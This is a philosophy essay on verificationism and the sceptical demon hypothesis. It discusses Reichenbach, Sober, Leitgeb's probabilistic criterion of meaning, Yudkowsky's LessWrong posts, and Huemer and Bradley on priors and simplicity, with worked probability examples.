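The undetectable demon hypothesis satisfies the first principle if a prior probability is enough to determine a weight. *Ornithology in a Cubical World* states a stricter version, which requires that it be physically possible to have empirical evidence that lets us assign a probability to the sentence. It is at best doubtful that the hypothesis satisfies this version, because evidence does not bear on how probable the undetectable demon is compared with the ordinary world.

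The second principle has a similar complication. If Anna starts by giving the demon hypothesis a sixth of the probability of the ordinary one, no observation changes that ratio. The two never have the same weight, so the principle does not make them the same hypothesis. To make them the same, Reichenbach would have to say that a hypothesis can get its weight only from observation, and that observation does not give these two different weights. Anna's odds of one to six would then have no basis, and the verificationist's claim that the two worlds are the same would look more plausible.

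Just before *Impressions and the External World* begins, Reichenbach restates the second principle in terms of action, so that two sentences have the same meaning if they would lead us to the same actions under all possible conditions. He says this rules out any meaning beyond the empirical, because a sentence has only as much meaning as we can use in action. He also thinks it brings his view close to pragmatism, with a better justification than the pragmatists had for connecting meaning with action. The restatement assumes that people who expect the same observations will always act in the same way, which may be false of anyone who cares about things they will never observe.

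### Meaningful but unknowable

Two later American philosophers kept this tradition's use of probability but dropped its theory of meaning. Brian Skyrms, quoted in *Vindicating the verifiability criterion*, wrote in 1984 that the positivists had found something fundamental but misidentified it: "Knowability was conflated with meaningfulness". He thought that the verification principle, put in its proper place, is a truism about knowledge from experience.

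The principle is far easier to accept as a truism about knowledge than as a truism about meaning, which is what Schlick called it. If nothing could raise or lower the probability of a claim, it is hard to see how anyone could learn from experience that it is true. But a sceptic will accept the principle too. Experience cannot raise or lower the probability of a matched demon hypothesis against the ordinary one, so Anna cannot learn from experience that there is no such demon, and the closure argument relies on this. If she knows there is no such demon, she must know it in some other way.

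Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, supposes that the sentence "Undetectable angels exist" is untestable but denies that it is gibberish, because we know what it says, how it is logically related to other statements, and how to discuss whether anyone could know it. The story of the undetectable demon makes sense for the same reasons. Anna can deduce from it that someone is deceiving her, and she can argue with Ben about whether either of them could ever find out.

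Sober replaced the verifiability criterion with a criterion of testability, on which a hypothesis is testable only against a particular rival. Roughly, the two hypotheses must give some observation different probabilities when we add background assumptions that we have independent reason to accept. The hypothesis of a demon who never makes mistakes is then testable against that of a careless demon, since finding candles among the spoons would tell them apart. It is not testable against the hypothesis of an ordinary world. Lutz (2010), in *On Sober's Criterion of Contrastive Testability*, objects that Sober puts too few restrictions on the background assumptions, so that almost any theory passes. Berlin and Church found a similar difficulty in Ayer's definitions. In a later version, Lutz (2011), in *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability I*, adds that, on Sober's criterion, nobody could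 be justified in believing something unless everybody else was too. Neither objection restores the positivists' view, because both concern which claims are testable, not which have a truth value.

Bas van Fraassen recommends a similar restraint about scientific theories, in a view known as constructive empiricism. He thinks we should read theories literally, so that "There are electrons" is true or false whether or not anyone can see an electron. But a physicist who accepts a theory only has to believe its claims about observable things. She can use the theory of electrons every day while suspending judgement on whether electrons exist.

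Van Fraassen's advice does not require Anna to suspend judgement about the demon. He counts tables and trees as observable, and the ordinary hypothesis and the demon hypothesis disagree about them. Someone who follows his advice and believes the scientific account of tables and trees has therefore already rejected the demon. For the advice to support scepticism, Anna would have to count only how things look and sound as observable, and then suspend judgement about her furniture as well. Van Fraassen does not draw the line there, so a sceptic who does would need a separate argument for it.

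### Leitgeb's theorem

Skyrms and Sober assumed that a sentence has meaning if it has truth conditions. Hannes Leitgeb (2024) takes no stand on how verifiability relates to meaning in that sense, but he thinks the criterion is correct, and even provable, in another sense of "meaning". He borrows this sense from linguists who describe the meaning of a sentence as the change it makes to what its hearers believe.

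His example is the sentence "At the Miami Open 2022 Alcaraz won 35 out of 50 drop shots". Someone who knows what a drop shot is will become more confident that Alcaraz won 35 of 50 attempts to make the ball fall just behind the net. Someone who doesn't know may hear the sentence and become no more confident of this, even though the sentence is good English and has truth conditions.

To make the idea exact, Leitgeb needs a set of sentences that people already understand and a set of probability functions. Each function represents one way in which a reasonable member of the community might spread their confidence over all the sentences of the language. He then defines his terms as follows:

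- B *confirms* A, relative to a probability function P, if P(A | B) is greater than P(A), and *disconfirms* A if it is smaller.
- A is *confirmable* if some understood sentence confirms it relative to some function in the set, and *disconfirmable* if some understood sentence disconfirms it relative to some function in the set.
- A is *meaningful* if, on some function in the set, learning A would change the probability of some understood sentence B.

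Learning A, on the standard account, means replacing the probability of every sentence with its probability given A. The argument for the criterion is then short:

1. A is meaningful if and only if, for some understood sentence B and some function P in the set, P(B | A) differs from P(B).
2. P(B | A) differs from P(B) if and only if P(A | B) differs from P(A).
3. P(A | B) differs from P(A) if and only if B confirms or disconfirms A.
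4. So A is meaningful if and only if it is confirmable or disconfirmable.

The second step comes from Bayes' theorem. P(B | A) divided by P(B) equals P(A | B) divided by P(A), because both equal P(A and B) divided by the product of P(A) and P(B). Suppose that on some afternoon the probability of a visitor is 0.1, the probability that the dog barks is 0.2, and the probability of both is 0.08. Learning that there is a visitor raises the probability of barking from 0.2 to 0.8, and hearing a bark raises the probability of a visitor from 0.1 to 0.4, a factor of four in both cases. If a visitor made no difference to the probability of barking, barking would make no difference to the probability of a visitor. So if learning that a sentence is true could change our confidence in other things, learning those things could change our confidence in the sentence.

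Whether a sentence is meaningful under Leitgeb's criterion depends on which probability functions and which evidence sentences we start with. Ayer had ridiculed Bradley's remark that the Absolute "enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress". For the positivists, no thermometer reading would make this more or less probable, so it was meaningless relative to their probability functions and to sentences about observations. Oxford idealists of Bradley's time might have thought that reports of biological or cultural evolution supported the remark, in which case it was meaningful relative to their probability functions. Skyrms had drawn the same conclusion: "One man's metaphysics may be another man's empirically meaningful proposition". Leitgeb accepts that his criterion therefore lacks the authority the positivists wanted, since it does not determine which probability functions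 people should have.

This relativity also helps Leitgeb with some of the old objections. Berlin had shown that Ayer's first definition made every sentence meaningful, because one could choose any premise to combine with it. In Leitgeb's version, probability functions replace these premises, but one has to specify the set of functions at the outset. The argument that joins the demon hypothesis to an observation with "and" is also no longer a problem. Suppose Anna gives the demon hypothesis a probability of 0.1, regards it as independent of everything she might see, and thinks there is an even chance that she is about to see something white. The probability of "There is a demon and I see something white" is 0.05. If she does see something white, it rises to 0.1, so the combined sentence is meaningful although the first half by itself is not. This was a problem in Hempel's argument because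 a sentence with a truth value seemed to need parts with truth values. Leitgeb's "meaningful" just means that hearing the sentence could make a difference, and one part of a sentence can be enough for that.

Leitgeb answers the charge of self-refutation with a metalanguage. We test whether the criterion for a language L is meaningful by applying another version of it, made for the language in which we talk about L. People can be more or less confident of the original criterion, and arguments for or against it can change their confidence, so it passes. If everyone became completely certain of it, it would count as meaningless, since hearing it would no longer change anyone's mind. Leitgeb thinks this harmless. Similarly, telling tennis fans what a drop shot is doesn't change their minds, because they already know.

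The answer works because so little depends on the word "meaningless". Leitgeb explicitly declines to follow the positivists in holding that an unconfirmable claim is not true. Under his criterion, a claim can be meaningless for a group of people who are all rightly certain that it is true, so the criterion can't be used to show that the demon hypothesis is neither true nor false.

### The demon and a third possibility

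Leitgeb does not discuss the demon. The following example is not his, and its numbers are only for illustration, but it uses his definitions.

Suppose first that everyone in the community thinks there are only two possibilities, the ordinary hypothesis and a matched demon. Anna is about to switch on the radio, and on either hypothesis the probability that she will seem to hear a weather forecast is 0.1. The overall probability is therefore also 0.1, and hearing the forecast leaves both hypotheses as probable as before. The same is true of every other observation. If the understood sentences are only those about how things look, sound and feel, they cannot confirm or disconfirm either hypothesis, so both are meaningless. The positivist may welcome this result for the demon, but it applies equally to the ordinary hypothesis that physical things cause most of our experience. Carnap similarly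 judged both the realist's and the idealist's theses meaningless.

Now suppose Anna considers a third hypothesis, that her experience is chaotic and follows no pattern. If it is, the radio could produce any jumble of noise, so she gives a weather forecast a probability of only 0.001. Her priors are 0.1 for the demon, 0.6 for the ordinary hypothesis and 0.3 for chaos. She switches on the radio and hears a forecast of showers in the west.

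| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demon | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | about 0.14 |
| Ordinary | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | about 0.85 |
| Chaos | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | about 0.004 |

Each posterior is the product in the fourth column divided by that column's sum, 0.0703. The forecast raises the probability of the demon from 0.1 to about 0.14, so it confirms the demon hypothesis, which is therefore meaningful. It also confirms the ordinary hypothesis, and the odds of the demon hypothesis against it are still one to six.

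Further forecasts will not make the demon hypothesis much more probable. Even if Anna rules out chaos completely, the probability of the demon hypothesis cannot rise above one in seven, because it gains only a fixed share of the probability that chaos loses, and the rest goes to the ordinary hypothesis.

Whether an undetectable demon is meaningful on this criterion depends on whether at least one person gives some probability to a third hypothesis that predicts different experiences, because Leitgeb requires only one suitable function in the set. It is hard to see why a sensible person could not entertain the chaotic hypothesis, so the demon will nearly always pass. Sober's approach is more informative. On his account, the demon hypothesis is testable against chaos but not against the ordinary hypothesis, and the sceptic needs only its untestability against the ordinary hypothesis.

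The choice of understood sentences matters just as much. Leitgeb does not require them to be about observations, so we could include "There is a tree outside", which most people understand. Suppose Anna again has only two hypotheses, the ordinary one and a demon who has made sure there are no trees. If she learned for certain that there was such a demon, the probability that there is a tree outside would fall to zero. The demon hypothesis is then meaningful without appeal to chaos. This seems right for a theory of communication, since hardly anything Anna could hear would change her beliefs more. But it gives her no way to test for the demon, because she would first have to establish that there is a tree.

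A person who is certain that there is no demon cannot use the criterion to dismiss him either. If every function in the set gives a sentence a probability of zero, there is no such thing as learning that the sentence is true, and Leitgeb sets it aside. The question of whether talk of the demon is meaningful therefore arises for Anna only if she gives him some chance of existing.

### The photon, the cake and the spaceship

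The choice between limiting meaning and limiting confidence also came up in an exchange on LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, argued in "Belief in the Implied Invisible" and "No Logical Positivist I" (August 2008) that untestable claims can have meaning and that we can often say how probable they are.

Suppose someone sends a photon, a particle of light, towards an empty region of space. If the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the photon will eventually be so far away that nothing it does can ever affect us. Yudkowsky argues that we should not believe it then disappears. We believe in the laws of physics because they are the simplest that fit a great deal of evidence, and those laws imply that the photon goes on existing. He calls this belief in the *implied invisible*. Someone who thought a monster ate the photon once it was out of reach would believe in an *additional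 invisible*, an extra event that no law or evidence supports. He suggests giving such extras their "unaltered prior probability", which is very low for something as unusual as the monster.

In the second post, Yudkowsky considers the claim that a chocolate cake suddenly formed in the centre of the sun and then dissolved. Nobody could check this, but we know what cakes and the sun are and how one thing can be inside another. He calls claims like this "meaningful, just almost certainly false". He adds that the usual view, that the spot held only hydrogen, helium and the like, is probably true even though no test could decide between it and the cake claim.

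These examples are less damaging to the positivists than they look. In *Seq Rerun No Logical Positivist I*, a later discussion of the second post, a commenter points out that even Ayer would not have called the sentence about the cake meaningless. General statements about how rarely cakes appear from nowhere have observable consequences, and they also apply to the sun. Schlick could add that we can describe an observer who sees the cake, even though nobody could survive there, and another who travels alongside the photon. On his version of the criterion, the cake and the photon are like the hidden demon, whom a technician could see. They do not show that a claim nobody could check from anywhere can be meaningful.

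*This Territory Does Not Exist*, a post of August 2020, defends a stronger verificationism against both of Yudkowsky's versions. It claims that "The photon exists" is meaningless if it is meant to say more than that our model of physics predicts our experience well, not that the photon disappears. It says the same of "This world really exists", on the grounds that nobody has explained what "really exists" means apart from what we should expect to experience. This is close to Carnap's view of external questions. The post also turns Yudkowsky's distinction against him. It argues that "These equations describe what I will experience" is enough for every prediction, so "These equations describe the universe" is a further belief and the real photon is the additional invisible.

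That last point is the demon problem again. A demon who works out what the laws of physics imply and shows us the results would make the first sentence true and the second false. No observation could favour either, so the odds formula applies with a likelihood ratio of 1, which amounts to Yudkowsky's advice to keep the prior probability unaltered. His argument about the photon doesn't settle what that prior should be, because it starts from laws that describe the universe, and a sceptic doubts that we are entitled to those. But the reply needs more than an unfavourable prior for the real photon. It has to assume something like the verification theory to get from "no difference in predictions" to "no difference in meaning".

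Yudkowsky's best example against that assumption is a spaceship sent so far away that, by the time its crew founds a colony, they can never send a message back. Someone might pay for the voyage purely for the sake of the people who will live there. Whether to pay depends on whether the ship will still exist once it is out of reach, though the donor will never observe any difference. Two beliefs that predict the same experiences for the donor therefore lead to different actions, so they differ in meaning by Reichenbach's restated principle.

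The reply calls this a tough question, but no harder for distant colonists than for the people next door. On this view, claims about other people's inner experience are equally meaningless, yet we go on helping our neighbours, so everything should "add up to normality". A verificationist less willing to call such claims meaningless could say that the colonists will make observations of their own. This works for the spaceship, but if a demon has invented Anna's sister, the sister makes no observations. Anna might give up a holiday to nurse a sister who feels pain, and would have no such reason if the sister didn't exist. Whether the sister exists therefore matters to Anna's choice, even though nothing Anna sees will ever reveal it.

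In September 2020 the same author published a follow-up, *The Short Case for Verificationism*, which starts from the physicist Max Tegmark's idea of a multiverse that contains every possible mathematical structure. The argument runs:

1. Such a multiverse is possible.
2. If it is possible, we cannot know that we are not in it.
3. If we are in it, claims about what our world is really like are meaningless, because we exist at once in worlds where they are true and in worlds where they are false.
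4. So we cannot know that such claims have meaning.

One commenter replied that this supports only the conclusion that we cannot know verificationism to be false, not verificationism itself. The third step also assumes that Anna's duplicates in different worlds are all one person. If they are separate people, Anna is in one particular world, and "A demon produces all my experience" is either true or false of her, even though she cannot tell which.

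Another commenter asked why something possible but improbable should matter so much. The author answered that the argument does not depend on probability. For that reason, it would not persuade someone who takes the methodological reading, for whom an unexcluded possibility is only a reason to stop short of certainty. Closure sceptics also argue from bare possibility when they say that Anna does not know she has hands because she cannot exclude a demon. She can reply that she gives the demon a very low probability, but then she has to justify that probability.

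## Can prior probability or explanation count against the demon?

If no evidence should change the odds between the ordinary hypothesis and a matched demon hypothesis, no evidence should make Anna surer of the ordinary one either. She started out thinking it six times as probable, but nobody has given her a reason for that number. Someone else could start at even odds, see everything Anna sees, and still think a demon as likely as not. That would satisfy the sceptic, who only has to deny that we have any reason to discount the demon and doesn't have to believe in it.

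### Why agnosticism is enough for the sceptic

The underdetermination argument needs only this kind of agnosticism. Vogel (2019), in *Is Cartesian Skepticism Too Cartesian?*, makes a similar argument about perception with the example of identical twins, Rex and Homer. You see Homer, but Rex would have the same effect on your eyes, so you can't know just by looking that it is Homer, even if you don't suspect that it is Rex.

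We can suspend judgement about electrons, as van Fraassen allows, and still believe in tables. But if Anna believes there is a tree outside her window, her belief is incompatible with a demon hypothesis on which there are no trees, so if she suspends judgement about that hypothesis, she must also suspend judgement about the tree.

With the twins, we often have other evidence. If Rex moved to Chile last year, we can be fairly sure that the man across the street is Homer. Anna has no such evidence against the demon, so anything that counts against the demon hypothesis has to lower its prior probability.

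### A thousand courses of experience

The following example is illustrative and not from the literature. Suppose Anna's experience could take any of 1,000 courses, and she starts with even odds between the ordinary hypothesis and a demon. On the ordinary hypothesis, orderly courses are more probable, and the one she observes has a probability of 1/10. The demon might produce any course, so on the demon hypothesis each has a probability of 1/1,000. Her observation is 100 times more probable on the ordinary hypothesis, so the odds against the demon go from even to 100 to one, and the demon's probability falls to 1/101.

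A sceptic can answer by describing a demon who is bent on producing exactly this course. That hypothesis has a likelihood of 1, ten times better than the ordinary hypothesis. But there are 1,000 such demons, one for each course, and they have to share the probability of 1/2 that Anna gave to there being a demon at all. If she has no reason to expect one plan more than another, each starts at 1/2,000. The comparison is then:

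- this demon: 1/2,000 × 1 = 1/2,000
- the ordinary hypothesis: 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20

The sceptic has raised the likelihood but lowered the prior by the same factor, so the odds are again 100 to one against the demon, and its probability is again 1/101.

Now consider a demon who copies. He works out how probable each course would be if there were a physical world, and picks one with those probabilities. This is a matched demon, so he too gives the observed course a probability of 1/10, and Anna's experience does nothing to the odds between him and the ordinary hypothesis. What she should believe depends on how much of the demon's half she gave to the copying demon at the start. If the rest goes to a demon who might produce any course, the results are:

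| Copying demon's share of the demon's prior | Probability of some demon afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | about 1% |
| 1/1,000 | about 1.1% |
| 1/10 | about 10% |
| 1/2 | about 34% |
| All of it | 50% |

Nothing Anna sees will tell her which row to use.

### Reichenbach's cubical world

Reichenbach thought that evidence could favour one of two theories even when they agree about everything we will ever observe. In *Impressions and the External World* he imagines that humanity lives inside a huge cube with walls of white cloth. Birds fly outside, and the sun casts their shadows on the ceiling. A friendly ghost has set up mirrors so that each bird also casts a shadow on one of the side walls. Nobody can see or hear the birds themselves, and a repulsive force keeps people away from the cloth.

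At first the inhabitants think the dark spots are all there is. Then, Reichenbach supposes, a Copernicus turns a telescope on them and notices that they come in pairs. If a spot on the ceiling has a short neck, so does its partner on the wall. If one loses its tail in a fight, the other does too at the same moment. He concludes that a single animal outside the cube causes each pair.

The positivists in the cube reply that "birds" is only another way of talking about pairs of spots. If they attributed the matching to chance, they would have to expect it to stop, and it doesn't. They propose instead that a law connects each spot on the ceiling with its partner on the wall. Their theory then predicts exactly what Copernicus's does. Reichenbach's physicist still thinks the birds are more probable, because whenever he has found matching shadows inside the cube, a third body was casting both.

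This probably does not help with our own situation. The inhabitants of the cube have seen plenty of shadows along with the things that cast them, but nobody has ever compared their own experiences with whatever causes those experiences. Even the inhabitants' record is less clear than Reichenbach suggests, because a spot on one thin sheet can shine through onto another sheet behind it, with no third body casting both. And if the argument works, it supports only a common cause, which could presumably be a ghost who projects both shadows himself, without any birds, since he can already arrange mirrors.

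Reichenbach applied the same reasoning to a prediction about death. "The world will go on as usual after I die" and "The world will go on as usual until I die and then vanish" agree about everything I will ever observe. He thought the first was far more probable, because many people like me have died without the world vanishing.

A few pages later Reichenbach describes a man who can resist this kind of inference. The man believes that things stop existing whenever he looks away. If he leaves a kettle on the fire and comes back to find it boiling, he says that his looking produced a boiling kettle. If he turns away from a tree and still sees its shadow, he calls the shadow an aftereffect of the tree. When told that things survive other people's looking away, he answers that he is a special case. Reichenbach admits that probability can't refute this man, and says that he speaks a different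 language from ours, with different assumptions about causes. Neuber (2021), in *Reichenbach*, finds Reichenbach's position unstable, moving between full scientific realism and a kind of pragmatism. If our assumptions about causes come with our choice of language, Reichenbach is close to Carnap on the thing language, and a demon's victims could make the same choice.

### Waves on a beach

Elliott Sober, who proposed the criterion of testability against a rival, went back to the cube in 2011 and found two arguments in it. The argument against chance compares likelihoods, since a match is much less probable by chance than with a common cause. The argument against a connecting law can't rely on likelihoods and has to use prior probabilities. Sober tried to strengthen this second argument with the idea of intervention, on which one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second.

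Suppose you are sitting on a beach, watching and hearing the waves break. You still hear them if you close your eyes, and still see them if you cover your ears. So neither experience causes the other, and something else must cause both. Sober considers whether this cause could be another experience, such as your intention to go to the beach. He thinks not, because the sights and sounds match more closely than the intention would lead us to expect. He challenges the solipsist to find a better cause within the mind.

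The solipsist might explain present experience by the experience of a moment ago. Perhaps seeing and hearing waves at one moment causes the sights and sounds of the next, so that when you close your eyes, the sound continues and causes the sights to return when you open them. This law is odd, but it refers only to experiences.

In 2021 a critic raised a different difficulty, based on a device that the physicist David Mermin described. Two boxes stand far apart, each with a three-position switch and a lamp that flashes red or green when a particle arrives. When the switches are in the same position, the lamps always agree. When the switches are in different positions, the lamps agree a quarter of the time. Moving one switch doesn't change how often the other lamp flashes red.

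The natural explanation, that the two particles leave a common source with the same instructions (a colour for each position of the switch), does not fit the results. There are three positions and only two colours, so at least two positions would share a colour, and the lamps would agree at least a third of the time when the switches differ. They agree only a quarter of the time. So two things can match even though neither seems to cause the other and no ordinary common cause could explain it. The critic concluded that Sober's extension of Reichenbach's argument fails, but allowed that some interpreters of quantum theory have another defence against solipsism. Gao (2023), in *Quantum mechanics refutes solipsism*, argues on the contrary that quantum experiments prove that there is an external world.

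### Experiments on solipsism

In *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World*, Schwitzgebel and Moore tested solipsism directly. Schwitzgebel, the narrator, took seriously the view that nothing exists except his own stream of conscious experience, not even an unconscious part of his mind. He allowed himself introspection, ordinary reasoning, and memory of that one day. He reasoned that if solipsism were true, he should not encounter anything that calculated, remembered or planned better than he did.

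In the first experiment, he had two seconds to guess whether each of 20 four-digit numbers was prime. He then pasted the numbers into what seemed to be a spreadsheet that labelled them "prime" or "nonprime", and checked them all by hand. By that check, his guesses were right 11 times and the spreadsheet's labels 19 times. He later found that the one disagreement with the spreadsheet came from a mistake in his long division. With the numbers written as Roman numerals, the scores were 13 and 19, and the disagreement was again his mistake.

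In the second experiment his apparent graduate student, Alan Moore, read him 20 three-digit numbers twice, and later 20 groups of three letters. Schwitzgebel could recall 7 of the numbers and 8 of the letter groups. Moore then showed him what he said were the original lists and explained that the numbers were the decimal digits of 1/2012, without the opening zeros, and the letters were every other letter of the best-known lines of Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, minus one repeated group. Schwitzgebel confirmed by hand that the complete lists followed these rules. He estimated the chance that seven remembered items would fit some simple rule by accident at about one in a million, so something had apparently retained the items he had forgotten.

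The third experiment was 20 games of speed chess against Moore, at about five seconds a move. Schwitzgebel lost 17 and drew one by stalemate.

Schwitzgebel and Moore think it strained for a solipsist to appeal to laws that connect experiences directly. One of these laws would have to make the word "prime" appear next to any symbols that stand for a prime number, even though nothing in the symbols' appearance distinguishes them and Schwitzgebel did not know the numbers were prime. Schwitzgebel and Moore also consider a solipsism adjusted to predict exactly what the external-world hypothesis predicts, which they call jury-rigged and defective by ordinary scientific standards.

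These results are good evidence against a solipsist who expects chance performance, but not against the demon, since a cunning demon would know which numbers were prime and would play chess well. The authors acknowledge that the external world they have found could be an evil demon, so long as it can host intelligence. If Anna started with some confidence in solipsism and ran these experiments, the demon hypothesis would become more probable along with the ordinary one, just as both did when a weather forecast counted against chaos.

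### Round things that roll

Vogel (1990) also argues against the deceiver in *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, starting from the idea that being a sphere explains why something behaves like one. Suppose Anna rolls an orange across the table. It looks round from every side, feels round in her hand and doesn't stop on a flat face, and the single fact that it is round explains all of this. If what causes her experience isn't round, we need a longer explanation of why it acts in every way as if it were.

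In *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, Bradley (2021) reports Vogel's view that the ordinary hypothesis explains facts about space that sceptical hypotheses don't. For example, we never find two cups in exactly the same place. This needs no special arrangement if the cups are solid things in space, but if they are entries in a computer, the computer could store the same location for both unless the programmer adds a rule against it. Hasan (2018) develops this line of argument in *Skepticism and Spatial Objects*, assuming that a better explanation is more probable than a worse one.

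The sceptic can reply that the demon hypothesis may require fewer things to exist. It may need only Anna, the demon and his thoughts, while the ordinary hypothesis needs billions of people and far more objects. Bertrand Russell argued in 1912 that belief in physical objects was simpler than supposing that life was a dream. If a cat is hungrier when he next sees it, for example, that is easy to explain if the cat has gone on existing meanwhile. Schwitzgebel and Moore share his aim but find it odd to call a universe with so much in it simpler than a single stream of experience. Vogel measures simplicity by how few separate assumptions an explanation needs, and by that measure a demon who has to imitate oranges does worse. But we then have to say why that measure, rather than a count of what exists, bears on truth.

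### Theories that could explain anything

Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, argues that the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis is a bad explanation because it would fit almost any experience. If all we know is that scientists are stimulating a brain, the brain could be having any sequence of experiences. To show what most of these would be like, he had a computer fill a 1,000 by 1,000 grid of points with random colours 200 times. Every picture looked like static. If every sequence were equally probable, the brain would almost certainly experience something like that rather than a kitchen with a table in it.

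The sceptic will say that the scientists wouldn't choose at random, so Huemer also considers what they might be like. They might want to give the brain pleasure, make it laugh, or show it nothing but purple, and he thinks several of these aims make more sense than perfectly simulating a bland life in the early twenty-first century. Their equipment might break down or respond too slowly. They would also have to write an enormous program without any bugs that the brain would notice. So only a small share of the possible vats would give anyone experience like ours.

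Huemer's argument depends only on general features of our experience, such as how easily we can interpret it as showing lasting objects. One might object that the ordinary hypothesis doesn't predict much either, since a person in a real world could have been living on Mars. Huemer grants that any broad hypothesis makes the exact details of experience very improbable. He also admits that a real world could have been chaotic, so the ordinary hypothesis has to assume lasting objects and laws of nature. But the vat hypothesis needs the same assumption for the vat, the computer and the scientists, and it still doesn't predict that the brain's experience will be orderly.

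If the sceptic adds that the scientists do give the brain orderly experience, Huemer replies that this only moves the problem. The probability of the enlarged hypothesis is the probability of the original one multiplied by the probability that such a brain would have orderly experience, and he has already argued that the second probability is tiny. The hypothesis of a demon bent on exactly one course has the same problem.

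The copying demon is the harder case. The economist Bryan Caplan asked Huemer online why we shouldn't compare the real world with a simulation *of* the real world. Huemer again treated the imitation as an extra assumption that the sceptic adds to the vat hypothesis. How much that assumption lowers the hypothesis's probability depends on how many deceivers would want to imitate a world like ours. That is a fair question about scientists. But Descartes' demon is omnipotent, so he isn't limited by bugs or slow computers, and his wish to deceive gives him a reason to make his victims' experience orderly. He would still have to prefer this orderly world to all the others that would deceive Anna just as well, but the ordinary hypothesis also leaves open which orderly world we live in. That leaves the probability that an all-powerful being would want to deceive anyone in this way, and it is hard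 to see how to estimate it. It might be one in ten or one in a billion.

Logic also doesn't make the copying demon less probable than the ordinary world. A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, but this rule applies to a demon who exists alongside the physical world, and the sceptic's demon replaces it. We can say that the demon hypothesis is more complicated, because the demon's plan has to include everything in our physics and there is a demon besides. But this makes it less probable only if more complicated hypotheses are less probable.

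Huemer also considers a theory that gives our experience some strange cause but could explain *only* experience roughly like ours. He says we would take it seriously, but as a new theory about the nature of reality rather than a sceptical one. Copernicus, after all, contradicted what everyone seemed to see. Huemer's response resembles Chalmers's view of simulated worlds. It suits a theory on which tables turn out to be something unexpected better than one on which Anna's sister doesn't exist.

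### How much simplicity is worth

Bradley grants defenders of the ordinary hypothesis a rule that gives simpler hypotheses higher priors, and asks how far it helps them. There is a good argument for the rule. There is a simplest hypothesis but no most complicated one, because we can always add something. Since the probabilities must add up to one, they must eventually get smaller as hypotheses get more complicated, and it would be arbitrary to put the peak anywhere but at the simple end.

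Sceptical hypotheses also come in levels. There may be one universe with no simulations, or someone may have built a simulation, or people inside it may have built another, and so on without end. A demon could likewise be the victim of a greater demon. The rule makes a single universe with no simulations more probable than any one of the others, but Bradley thinks that all the hypotheses with simulations are together more probable than that one.

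That last claim depends on how fast the probabilities fall, which the rule does not specify, so a sceptic and a believer can both follow it. If each level is nine-tenths as probable as the one before, the single universe has a probability of only 10 per cent, and the levels above it have a combined probability of 90 per cent. If each level is a tenth as probable as the one before, the single universe has a probability of 90 per cent.

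Bradley's second argument is that complicated hypotheses come in more versions. If there is one universe, Newton's laws either hold in it or don't. If there are two universes, there are four possibilities. If we give one universe and two universes a probability of 1/2 each, each version of the first gets 1/4 and each version of the second gets 1/8. This makes any particular sceptical story less probable, but it doesn't lower the combined probability of all the sceptical stories, which is what matters to the sceptic.

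Bradley also reads Reichenbach's cube in this way. We can't assume that correlated things have a common cause, because bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice have both risen for centuries without one. But the hypothesis that there is one thing outside the cube is simpler than the hypothesis that there are two, so it starts with a higher probability. That may be why we prefer one bird to two that happen to move together, but the demon is also one thing, so this argument doesn't count against it.

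### Who sets the priors?

A sceptic will ask why the world should be simple. The success of simple theories in science can't count against a matched demon, because he would have given us exactly the same history of successes. Bradley concedes that it has proved difficult to justify simplicity or any of the other virtues that people look for in explanations. Defenders of the ordinary hypothesis must therefore say that reason alone, before any experience, entitles us to prefer simple hypotheses.

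Huemer thinks that we have to accept something of this kind anyway. We never observe a probability. If we infer one from observations, such as inferring from many tosses that a coin is fair, we rely on a further judgement about how strongly the observations support that conclusion. Such judgements can't rest on one another forever or in a circle, so if any judgement of probability is justified, some must be justified without observation. Bradley adds that without limits on reasonable priors there are none on reasonable conclusions, since someone with crazy enough priors can reach crazy conclusions from any evidence. He recalls Russell's lunatic who believes that he is a poached egg, whom we could then condemn only for being in a minority.

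There must be some reasonable priors, but we still have to work out what they are. The usual proposal is to treat possibilities as equally probable unless we have a reason to favour one, but the result depends on how we divide them up. Huemer discusses a trip of 100 miles that took between one and two hours. If all the possible times are equally probable, there is a 1/2 chance that it took no more than an hour and a half. If all the possible speeds are equally probable, the chance is 2/3. He prefers the second answer because the speed explains the time and not the other way round. Similarly, a sceptic may list four possible causes of Anna's experience (a physical world, a demon, a computer and a dream) and give each a probability of 1/4. Huemer would say that this is the wrong way to divide the possibilities, but he admits that he has no complete account of how to find the right one.

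Estimates vary widely even among philosophers who agree that the demon is improbable. In *1% Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel gives all the radical sceptical scenarios a combined probability of about 1 per cent, and tries to persuade readers whose estimates are much lower to raise them to that figure. Huemer's argument suggests a probability close to zero.

But the sceptic needs priors too if he says that the two hypotheses are equally probable. Even odds are no more neutral than odds of a million to one, so he has to defend them. He could refuse to give any numbers, but Huemer replies that if we can't assess probabilities at all, we can't conclude that our beliefs about the world are unjustified, only that we don't know whether they are. That is a fair answer to a sceptic who asserts that they are unjustified, but less so to Grayling's sceptic, who asserts nothing and asks Anna for her grounds.

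Even if Anna arrives at a low probability for the demon, she may still not know that there isn't one. If she holds one ticket in a lottery of a million, she will very probably lose, but many people would deny that she knows this before the draw. Huemer answers that the same reasoning, applied to every ticket, would give her a false belief about the winning one, and she knows that one of the tickets will win. She has no such reason to think that at least one sceptical story is true. He sets aside the sceptic who says that any chance of error rules out knowledge.

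### Improbable or meaningless

Unlike a positivist who calls the demon hypothesis meaningless, Anna can say that there is probably no demon, provided she can defend her prior. She can also accept the closure principle and say she has good reason to believe what it requires. She needs no theory of meaning, and she can give low priors to both the hidden demon and the undetectable demon without deciding whose observations count.

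Anna needs a kind of justification for her low prior that the Vienna Circle rejected. "There is probably no demon" is a claim about the world, so on the Circle's view only experience could justify it, and experience can't justify it against a matched demon. Carnap later tried to include such judgements in logic by working out which probabilities the structure of a language allows. Bradley reports that most philosophers think this project failed, though he thinks some more modest principles may survive. Without something like them, Anna's low prior is a claim about the world that she makes before consulting experience, the kind of claim the positivists had hoped to avoid.
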